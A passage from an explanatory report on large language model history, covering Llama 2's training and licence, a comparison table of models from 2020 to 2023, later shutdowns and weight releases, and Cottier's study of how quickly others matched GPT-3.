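| Parameters | Processor-hours (A100) | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Released in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 184,320 | 0.8 × 10²³ | 45.3% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 368,640 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 54.8% | Yes |
| 34 billion | 1,038,336 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6% | No |
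| 70 billion | 1,720,320 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% | Yes |

The compute figures are estimates from C ≈ 6ND. The 70B model would have cost $4.3 million to train at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that MosaicML charged for this version of the A100. Meta held back the 34B model because it had not had time for enough red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

Llama 2's design is close to LLaMA's. The input window doubled to 4,096 tokens, and the two larger models share keys and values between attention heads, as Falcon-40B does. The loss was still falling when training ended. Meta disclosed less about the training data than it had for LLaMA five months earlier, when it listed every source and its share. It described the data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data" that gave extra weight to factual sources and contained nothing from Meta's own services. Other developers could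 therefore copy the model's design but could not reconstruct its training data, as Together had done with LLaMA's.

Touvron and colleagues ran the main downloadable models through their own tests:

| Model | MMLU | Common sense | Factual knowledge | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | 46.9% | 64.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.4% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
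| LLaMA 65B | 63.4% | 70.7% | 60.5% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9% | 71.9% | 63.6% | 35.2% | 37.5% |

Except for MMLU, each column is an average of two or more tests. Llama 2 beat LLaMA by a moderate margin in every column, but companies could not use LLaMA. The best model they had been free to use until then was Falcon-40B. Llama 2 scored 13 points higher than Falcon-40B on MMLU and more than twice as high on mathematics and programming. Even the 13B version of Llama 2, with a third of the parameters, was within a point of Falcon-40B on MMLU.

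### How Meta tuned the chat versions

Meta also released a version of each size tuned for conversation, called Llama 2-Chat. The tuning followed the three steps that OpenAI had used to make GPT-3 follow instructions, but on a much larger scale.

The first step was training on written examples. Meta began with public instruction data, then set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of 27,540 that it had commissioned, and the results improved notably. When the team compared 180 of the human answers with the model's own, the model's were often as good. The team concluded that people's time was better spent judging answers than writing them.

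For the second step, annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different versions of the model, and rated the one they chose as significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. Meta collected 1.4 million such comparisons and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict, as when a user asks for instructions for making a bomb.

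A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training minimises

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Without the margin m, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other. The team made m larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. With a margin of 1, the same one-point lead gives a loss of 0.69, so the model has to move the two scores further apart. The finished helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on 81% of the pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of those with a negligible difference. People disagreed with one another more on the close pairs too.

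In the third step, the 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team trained it further on the answer with the highest reward. The smaller models learned from the 70B's best answers rather than their own. Meta repeated this for five rounds and collected new comparisons every week, because a reward model becomes unreliable once the chat model's answers differ from those the reward model was trained on. By the third round, the model had become worse at writing rhymes. The team had been using only answers from the previous round, and the problem went away when they added the best answers from all earlier rounds. In the last round, they added the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI had used.

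Human feedback was the part of building a chat model that outsiders found hardest to afford. Alpaca and Vicuna had avoided the expense by training on the output of OpenAI's models. Meta paid for more than a million human judgements and released the resulting Llama 2 chat models for free.

### Llama 2 against the closed models

For the closed models, Touvron and colleagues relied on scores that OpenAI and Google had published:

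| Test | Llama 2 70B | PaLM 540B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 (large) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 80.7% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 29.9% | 26.2% | 48.1% | – | 67.0% |

Llama 2 matched PaLM, which Google had kept private in 2022, with an eighth of the parameters and a third of the training compute, and anyone could download it. It was also level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in general knowledge and school mathematics, but far behind in programming. GPT-4 was well ahead of Llama 2 on everything.

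Meta said that people comparing answers rated Llama 2-Chat about as highly as some closed models, and that it "may be a suitable substitute" for them. The evidence for safety is weaker than the evidence for knowledge. Raters judged answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, but they applied Meta's own content standards, which Touvron and colleagues conceded probably favoured Llama 2-Chat. Meta had tested the models only in English.

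### The licence, and whether Llama 2 was open source

Users had to give Meta their contact details and accept its Llama 2 Community License Agreement. Under several conditions, the license lets people use, change and pass on the models for free, including in commercial products.

Under the best known restriction, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Fortune (2023) noted that this appeared to shut out some of Meta's social media rivals, such as Snapchat with 750 million users. Only users in that month count, so a start-up that later grows past the limit keeps its rights. Very few companies were large enough to be affected, and most of those could train their own models.

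Another clause, which affected far more developers, forbids using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Llama 2. A company could build a product on Llama 2-Chat but could not use it to write training examples for MPT or Falcon, the way Stanford had used OpenAI's model for Alpaca. Users who sue Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property lose their licence. An acceptable use policy also bans many uses, including military use, disinformation, operating critical infrastructure and presenting the model's text as human writing.

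Meta called Llama 2 "open source". In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the release but asked Meta to correct the label. The acceptable use policy excludes whole fields of use, as BLOOM's licence had, and the 700-million clause breaks a separate rule against discriminating against persons or groups. The organisation argued that nobody can know in advance where a technology will be useful. Linux, for instance, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy rules out work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances that might benefit society. The organisation said that even a duty to obey the law is a problem if laws conflict or are unjust. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, EleutherAI also objected to the label, though it called the licence Meta's most permissive so far.

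The Open Source Initiative was right that Llama 2 is not open source. For an ordinary business, that mattered less than the change from LLaMA, which let it put a model with GPT-3.5's level of general knowledge into a product without paying for a licence. The restrictions still leave users dependent on how Meta interprets a broad policy, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks it. Meta kept the 700-million-user clause in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covers models it released in 2025.

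### Falcon-180B

TII released a much larger model, Falcon-180B, in September 2023. It has about as many parameters as GPT-3 but took 12 times as much compute to train (3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP). TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 A100s. Almazrouei and colleagues reported that it scored 70.6% on MMLU, just above GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but far below GPT-4. They also estimated that open models trailed closed ones in training compute by about 18 months.

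TII released Falcon 180B under a new licence instead of Apache 2.0, which it had used before. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) explains that the new licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who offers the model to others as a shared online service to have a separate agreement with TII. Companies could still run the model for their own products, but that took about eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. Smaller customers would have needed cloud services, which were the services the licence restricted.

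## All the models in one table, and what became of them

Between May 2020 and July 2023, developers announced at least 25 large language models that could handle English and were not just tuned versions of older models. The table lists them in order of announcement and includes only the largest member of each family. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP, and ≈ marks an estimate. Most estimates come from C ≈ 6ND, but the one for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. A dash marks a missing figure, usually because the developer kept it secret. "None" means the public got neither the weights nor an API. "In circulation" means many people hold copies of the weights, whether or not the developer still hosts them.

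| Date | Model | Developer (country) | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Access at release | Access now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI (US) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 | API | Withdrawn |
| Jun 2021 | GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI (international) | 6 billion | 402 billion | ≈ 0.15 | Open weights | In circulation |
| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | 300 billion | ≈ 3.2 | API | Withdrawn |
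| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia (US) | 530 billion | 270 billion | ≈ 8.6 | None | None |
| Dec 2021 | Unnamed research model | Anthropic (US) | 52 billion | 400 billion | ≈ 1.2 | None | None |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | 280 billion | 300 billion | ≈ 5.0 | None | None |
| Dec 2021 | GLaM | Google (US) | 1.2 trillion (96.6 billion active) | 600 billion | ≈ 3.5 | None | None |
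| Jan 2022 | LaMDA | Google (US) | 137 billion | – | 3.6 | None | None |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI (international) | 20 billion | 472 billion | ≈ 0.57 | Open weights | In circulation |
| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind (UK) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | ≈ 5.9 | None | None |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google (US) | 540 billion | 780 billion | ≈ 25 | None | None |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta (US) | 175 billion | 300 billion | ≈ 3.1 | Gated weights | Copies with approved applicants |
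| Jun 2022 | YaLM-100B | Yandex (Russia) | 100 billion | – | – | Open weights | In circulation |
| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience (international) | 176 billion | 366 billion | ≈ 3.9 | Open weights | In circulation |
| Aug 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu.AI (China) | 130 billion | 400 billion | ≈ 3.1 | Gated weights | Copies with approved applicants |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA 65B | Meta (US) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | ≈ 5.5 | Gated weights | In circulation since the leak |
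| Mar 2023 | Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | over 60 billion | – | – | API | Withdrawn |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | – | – | ≈ 210 | API | Original version withdrawn |
| Mar 2023 | Claude | Anthropic (US) | – | – | – | API | Withdrawn |
| Mar 2023 | Falcon-40B | TII (UAE) | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 | Open weights (from May) | In circulation |
| Mar 2023 | Cerebras-GPT | Cerebras (US) | 13 billion | ≈ 260 billion | ≈ 0.2 | Open weights | In circulation |
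| Apr 2023 | Pythia | EleutherAI (international) | 12 billion | 300 billion | ≈ 0.2 | Open weights | In circulation |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google (US) | – | – | – | API | Withdrawn |
| Jun 2023 | MPT-30B | MosaicML (US) | 30 billion | 1 trillion | ≈ 1.8 | Open weights | In circulation |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta (US) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | ≈ 8.4 | Open weights | In circulation |

Google showed LaMDA in May 2021 but first gave the model's size in its January 2022 paper, so the table uses the later date.

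### Counts by year

| Year | None | API | Gated weights | Open weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2023 (to July) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 25 |

In 2021 most developers published a paper about their model but kept the model to themselves. None of the ten models from 2023 was handled that way. Companies may still have been building models for internal use, but after ChatGPT they could make money by selling access, and they had less reason to tell competitors about a model that wasn't for sale.

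The nine models with open weights are the largest group by count, but most of them were small. Only BLOOM and Llama 2 are known to have taken more compute to train than GPT-3 (YaLM-100B's figure is missing). Six of the seven unreleased models took more compute than GPT-3.

Developers who sold access also disclosed less over time. OpenAI and AI21 published the size and the number of training tokens of GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-2 models* gives a rough size for Jurassic-2, "over 60 billion parameters", which is the only such figure for the four API models of 2023. The sizes of all twelve models with open or gated weights are known, and would be hard to keep secret because anyone with the file can count the parameters.

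### What the table leaves out

The number of unreleased models is a minimum, because companies may have trained models they never disclosed. DeepMind, for example, did not disclose Gopher for a year. The table also omits models built mainly for languages other than English, such as HyperCLOVA in Korean and PanGu-α in Chinese.

The table leaves out fine-tuned versions, which would make it several times longer. InstructGPT, Codex and the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT all descend from GPT-3, and Alpaca and Vicuna descend from LLaMA. Google made Minerva, a model for mathematics and science, by training PaLM on another 38.5 billion tokens. Without GPT-3.5, the table has no API model for 2022, although ChatGPT was that year's most important release.

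The table also omits two specialised models. Meta's Galactica, from November 2022, had 120 billion parameters and was meant for scientific text. BloombergGPT, from March 2023, had 50 billion, and about half its training text came from the financial data company Bloomberg. Some commercial models, such as Cohere's Command and Inflection-1, are left out because so little is known about them that most of their entries would be blank.

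### OpenAI switches off GPT-3

On 6 July 2023, twelve days before Meta released Llama 2, OpenAI announced that it would retire the original GPT-3 models. It shut them down on 4 January 2024. OpenAI reported that its newer chat interface accounted for 97% of the use of its GPT models through the API, and said it wanted to make better use of its computing capacity, some of which is tied up by a model even when few people use it.

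The shutdown covered all four sizes of the base model (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci) and the instruction-tuned versions, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Customers who had fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on their own data lost it too, and had to train a replacement on a newer base model. Microsoft kept the originals on its cloud service a little longer, until 14 June 2024, for customers who already had them running.

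OpenAI replaced the four base models with two, babbage-002 and davinci-002. In *davinci-002*, OpenAI describes the second as the successor to both Curie and Davinci. Like them, it was not trained to follow instructions. But its training text runs to September 2021, more than a year after the GPT-3 paper. It cost $2 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Davinci, and was probably much cheaper to run. It was certainly a different model from GPT-3, so a researcher who tested it in GPT-3's place could learn how an OpenAI base model behaves but could not check a result from 2020.

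OpenAI also planned to shut down the substitute, davinci-002, on 28 September 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its schedule of shutdown dates. The suggested replacements, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini, are not base models. OpenAI withdrew the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version to end on 23 October. A November 2026 copy of the schedule no longer lists davinci-002 or the June 2023 version of GPT-4 among the coming shutdowns, which suggests that both ended on time.

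### Which experiments can still be repeated

Because of these shutdowns, much of the research described so far can no longer be fully repeated. Anyone can rerun EleutherAI's 2022 tests on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but not on Curie or the full GPT-3, the OpenAI models in the same comparison. OpenAI has also shut down text-davinci-002, the most accurate of the 30 models in Stanford's HELM comparison, and text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training examples and was then the model Alpaca was compared against.

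Researchers can also use old weights to help settle disputes. In 2023 Hugging Face explained the contradictory MMLU scores of Falcon and LLaMA by running three scoring programs on the same models. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that for GPT-3 today, or try a new test on it, but researchers can still use any new method on BLOOM, which is almost the same size.

API users have sometimes had very little warning. According to OpenAI's schedule, the company announced the end of four Codex models on 20 March 2023 and shut them down on 23 March. One of them, code-davinci-002, is listed again with the date 4 January 2024, so OpenAI must have kept it running in some form. The company now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and in some cases can provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Dedicated capacity may help a large customer, but a university group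 checking someone else's paper is unlikely to be able to pay for it.

The nine models with open weights don't depend on their developers in this way. Seven have the Apache 2.0 licence, and the licences of BLOOM and Llama 2 also let recipients pass the models on under the same conditions. If a developer deletes its download page, someone else can lawfully repost the files. Access to OPT-175B and GLM-130B is less secure, because Meta and Tsinghua gave approved organisations the weights for their own research. A researcher without a copy has to rely on the developer still approving applicants, or on a colleague who has the weights.

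Even with the file, researchers need suitable hardware, and somebody has to keep the software that runs the model working. Money or effort can solve these problems, but researchers can't recover a withdrawn API model unless the developer makes it available again. A developer could prevent this loss by publishing a model's weights once the model has lost its commercial value. Elon Musk's company xAI did roughly this with Grok-2 in August 2025, a year after its launch.

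### AI21 and TII after their first models

AI21 retired Jurassic-1, its GPT-3 competitor, before OpenAI retired GPT-3. Shinan's *Transitioning to Jurassic-2* told customers that all Jurassic-1 models would be retired on 1 June 2023, less than two years after launch, and that they should retrain their custom versions on Jurassic-2.

Jurassic-2 did not last long either. AI21 released Jamba in April 2024 and planned to retire the Jurassic models in the third quarter of that year, though some partners' sites might keep them longer. Jamba combines the usual attention layers with newer Mamba layers. Attention needs more computation and memory as a text gets longer, whereas a Mamba layer carries forward a running state of fixed size. Jamba can take in 256,000 tokens, compared with Jurassic-1's 2,048.

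The move also changed how people had to write prompts. A Jurassic base model would continue the words "One fish, two fish…" without an instruction to do so. AI21 Labs' *Migrating from Jurassic to Jamba* advises customers to write "Please complete this sentence" first, because Jamba is designed to follow instructions. The new API also no longer returned data on individual tokens, only their total number.

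AI21 had never released Jurassic's weights, but it released Jamba's. The 2025 version of Jamba Large has 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active for any token, and comes under what AI21 calls the Jamba open model licence. By May 2026, AI21 Labs' *Jamba* presented the whole series as a "Family of Open Models".

AI21's openness and its early start as the first company to offer an alternative to GPT-3 did not make its business secure. *After layoffs of more than 60% of employees* (Orbach, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that AI21 cut its staff from 180 to 70 in May 2026 and that its co-founder Amnon Shashua left in July. The company had raised $636 million since 2017. According to *We went through five stages of grief in an hour* (Gilad, 2026, in Hebrew), an interview with the two remaining founders, it had changed its business focus four times.

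TII kept publishing Falcon models after Falcon-180B, but they were much smaller. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters. Falcon 3, released that December, had up to 10 billion. Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, had up to 34 billion and combines attention with Mamba layers, as Jamba does.

### Meta closes its best model, then releases a version

Meta continued to release weights for two more generations. The largest version of Llama 3.1, from July 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

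6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 45 times the compute of Llama 2 and nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Its Maverick version is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters.

A year later Meta changed course. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new division Meta Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), people could use the model on Meta's website and app, but only selected partners could use the API. Epoch AI lists the model under "API access". Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, and noted that Meta hoped to open-source later versions.

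Meta also disclosed less about how it had built Muse Spark than it had about LLaMA. It wrote that its new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, an estimate based on a scaling law fitted to small models. Outsiders could not check this because Meta gave neither the model's size nor the compute it had used.

The closed period was short. In July, Meta opened an API for Muse Spark 1.1 to developers as a public preview (Fortune, 2026). In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a dense model with 30 billion parameters distilled from Muse. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which has none of the Llama licences' special conditions. But Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* points out that Meta's best model was still available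 only through its API.

On 15 October 2026 Meta published weights for the large model too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any token. Lambert (2026) agrees in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that it was the most capable US open-weight model, though several Chinese open models were stronger. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. Meta gave this version additional safety training because it was releasing the weights.

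Meta advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model would need 1,632 gigabytes, so the software must store each parameter in about ten bits or fewer. Ten-bit storage rounds the parameters less than the 4-bit version of LLaMA that Willison ran on a laptop in 2023, but the two desktops cost far more.

Muse Spark's weights reached the public about six months after the model itself, assuming the open version is close to the hosted one.

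## How long it took others to match GPT-3, and what slowed them

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so other developers who wanted a similar model had to train their own. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines how long this took and why. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, studied nine cases, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience building large language models.

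Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense model that predicts the next token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Compute is a crude measure of ability because developers can waste it, but it allows comparisons between models that were tested differently. By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 such models, including GPT-3. Seven of them are among the nine cases, and the other two cases, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, fell short of the threshold.

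The survey leaves out Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model from 2021, which took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It also omits Yandex's YaLM-100B, which trained for 65 days on 800 A100s and would have used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP even at a tenth of the processors' peak speed. Cottier warns that many of the study's estimates span an order of magnitude and that all the cases come from one narrow field.

### Counting from the paper or from the training run

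DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI's paper. The next comparable models, Naver's HyperCLOVA and AI21's Jurassic-1, came after about 12 months, and Meta published its replica, OPT-175B, after 23. Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, but Cottier gave only even odds that it matched GPT-3, partly because estimates of its training compute differ tenfold. Cottier thought AI21 finished training Jurassic-1 in June 2021, give or take two months.

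These intervals mix two kinds of date. The seven months for Gopher run to the end of its training, while the 23 months for OPT run to its publication. Both start with GPT-3's paper, although the model was older than that. Cottier's guess, made with low confidence, is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. Separating the dates gives quite different lags:

| Model | Training finished | Announced | From GPT-3's paper to end of training | From GPT-3's paper to announcement | From end of GPT-3's training to end of training |
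|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October 2019 (guess) | May 2020 | – | – | – |
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | 7 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | June 2021 (estimate) | August 2021 | 12 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| OPT-175B | January 2022 | May 2022 | 19 months | 23 months | 27 months |

The fastest rival needed seven months to match GPT-3 after learning that it worked. Cottier guesses that OpenAI's technical lead over DeepMind was about twice that long.

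The 23-month figure for OPT also overstates how quickly Meta matched GPT-3. Cottier counts a model as a replica if it has the same design as the original and scores within 2% of it on the same tests. OPT's average was about 2% lower than GPT-3's, so it only just qualified. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. Stanford's HELM results support this, at least on factual knowledge.

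By a stricter standard, people waited longer for the weights of a model equal to GPT-3. GLM-130B, which scored about a point higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, came out 26 months after OpenAI's paper, but only approved applicants could get the weights. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 on most tests, leaked 33 months after the paper. Falcon-40B, which companies could use freely, came out after 36 months.

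### What a replica cost

Cottier estimated the resources behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
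| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier calculated the totals by assuming that a project uses two to five times as much computing as its final training run, so they are not independent evidence. That assumption was based on intuition and one expert's opinion, and the multiple varies a lot in practice. EleutherAI used only a third of its computing for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, but its volunteers had already trained several smaller models, and one volunteer thought the team had probably been a bit lucky.

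Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better processors. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, with a peak speed of 125 teraFLOP/s, and Meta used the A100, with 312. The two cost about the same to rent when Cottier compared them. Cottier wrote that the A100 could be up to six times as efficient, because it also has more than twice the memory, so a model fits on fewer of them. But the extra V100s needed to hold a model also add computing power, so the difference in memory should not count in full on top of the difference in speed.

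A better breakdown uses the share of peak speed that each team achieved. In a later reply to a reader, Cottier gave this as 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT:

(312 / 125) × (47 / 21) ≈ 5.6

This leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for everything else, such as the hourly price. OPT's share was probably higher because the A100 had more memory and there was better software for splitting a model across processors. Cottier cautioned that developers may measure this share differently.

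Cottier's cost estimate for OPT's final run looks too low. Meta's two-month run on 992 A100s used 1.5 million processor-hours, which would cost $3 million at the $2 an hour that MosaicML charged in 2023. That is above the top of Cottier's range. A customer as big as Meta may have paid less per hour, but an estimate based on a successful run clearly leaves out much of the cost of failures and restarts.

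DeepMind's scaling results, published after Meta had trained OPT, suggested a way to cut costs further. Using the published version of DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculated that following these results would make a GPT-3 equivalent about three times cheaper. Under the corrected version, it would be only 1.6 times cheaper.

### How far skill can replace money

A skilled team wastes less computing, so it can manage with a smaller budget. Cottier put this into a simple model:

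budget = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and P is the standard rental price per operation for a processor working at full speed. D is the fraction of that price the developer actually pays, and U is the share of peak speed it achieves. K is the ratio of all the project's computing to the final run's. With GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and Google's price for an A100 in 2022, Q × P is about $0.82 million. Cottier's assumptions for three kinds of developer then give these budgets:

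| Developer | K | D | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own hardware | 2 | 0.30 | 50% | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 40% | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 0.63 | 30% | $8.6 million |

Cottier gave wider ranges in the summary for Rethink Priorities, estimating about $2 million ($0.5–5 million) for the top three to seven laboratories and $10 million ($3–30 million) for the team of four.

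D depends mainly on whether a developer owns its hardware or can commit to a long lease, though the model treats it, like K and U, as a sign of talent. D accounts for a factor of two in the nearly ninefold difference between the leading laboratory and the team of four, so part of the difference the model attributes to talent is due to wealth.

### How the recipe spread

Cottier distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion:

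- **Open publication:** the developer releases the model, or allows someone else to.
- **Replication:** another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets nearly the same scores.
- **Incremental research:** another developer changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model.
- **Multiple discovery:** two developers arrive at the same result independently.

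Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models, besides GPT-3 itself, that came before OPT. All nine came from incremental research and differed from GPT-3 in some way. Gopher was larger, for example, and Jurassic-1 had a different vocabulary. Developers get little credit for an exact copy, while a bigger or slightly different model may set a record or serve another language. OPT made open publication the main way the capability spread. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (range 200–3,000) were eligible to receive its weights, compared with 73 people in the core teams that had built the models in the study.

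Cottier doubted that independent discovery played much of a role in others matching GPT-3. DeepMind was already working on larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but Geoffrey Irving, one of the Gopher researchers, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier thought another developer would have needed six more months (range 1–18) to discover the same things without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws.

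A related estimate is that GPT-3 arrived 11 months (5–17) earlier than experts would have expected. It is a weighted average of three guesses:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 25-month guess comes from extending the average trend in training compute. The 2-month guess allows for ambitious projects that use about ten times as much compute as the trend, and the 12-month guess comes from one researcher's offhand remark. Two of the three guesses lie outside the final range of 5 to 17 months, so the range is too narrow. Cottier acknowledged that it should probably be wider.

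The study leaves out leaks and theft because Cottier knew of no case involving a GPT-3-like model. LLaMA leaked about three months after Cottier finished writing.

Even when a developer withholds its model, other people may publish the parts needed to build one. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". OpenAI kept its training software private, but other developers could build on Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and Meta trained OPT partly on EleutherAI's Pile. On a scale of 1 to 5, Cottier rated open software tools the most important driver of the cascade (5), followed by details that accumulate in research papers (4), then smaller open models and open datasets (3 each).

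Cottier also guessed how much time each kind of openness saved, or would have saved:

| What OpenAI did | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Published its training settings | Saved EleutherAI two weeks to a month, and would save a replica 8% (1–20%) of its computing |
| Withheld its training code | Cost EleutherAI two months (one to six) and Meta two weeks (one to six) |
| Withheld its training text and the code to process it | Cost EleutherAI four weeks (one to ten) |

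By these estimates, the missing code and text delayed a group of volunteers by about three months. The missing code delayed Meta by only a few weeks, which explains very little of a 23-month lag.

### Why large companies waited

Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by machine-learning and engineering skill. The evidence for ranking compute first is mostly its share of total costs. Cottier estimated that computing cost 16 times (3–81) as much as salaries in an average project of this kind. For GPT-3, it cost 31 times (7–97) as much as collecting the raw text. The PanGu-α project may have run short of compute, since its model had 207 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. Cottier thought that a deadline or a technical fault could equally well explain the short training.

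Cottier judged that a core team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more, and that about 40% (15–60%) of its members would have to work on training infrastructure. A researcher told Cottier that universities struggle to hire engineers for this work, because PhD students don't learn how to split a model over many machines or get credit for doing it.

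The largest item in a budget is not necessarily what causes the delay. Salaries are a poor measure of how hard it is to find people who can do the work, as Cottier conceded, and several of the slowest developers were rich. Meta could have afforded a few million dollars in 2020, but it began the OPT project more than 16 months after OpenAI's paper. It had a trained model 78 days later, 19 months after the paper.

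Cottier similarly concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the processors, text and engineers, but had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. DeepMind was paying more attention and overtook GPT-3 in seven months, while Google took an estimated 18 months with PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that such a model might not have been a priority.

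Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up diffusion. The GPT-3 paper attracted little public interest at first, and for six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. Searches surged in mid-July 2020, when early users of the API showed on Twitter that the model could write working code. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18, but Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the paper from that of the excitement afterwards. OpenAI's API kept the weights private, but it also gave competitors a good reason to build their own models.

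The other two accelerating factors, donated compute and open training tools, mattered more to developers with little money. French public agencies provided about €3 million worth of computing for BLOOM, and Zhipu.AI sponsored the training of GLM-130B. Compute was the main obstacle for such groups. Cottier was 85% confident that nobody had built a GPT-3-like model by mid-2022 without the involvement of a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital. The state-funded TII had its own by March 2023, but it was an exception. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) attributed 71 of 81 models above 10²³ FLOP to industry alone, six to companies working with universities, two to universities alone and two to government institutions.

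Developers also slowed their competitors by waiting to publish. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier, and that both delayed partly to keep powerful models from spreading. OpenAI's delay probably held other developers back by about as long, since its paper persuaded them that large models worked. DeepMind's delay probably mattered less, because they already knew this by then.

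### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

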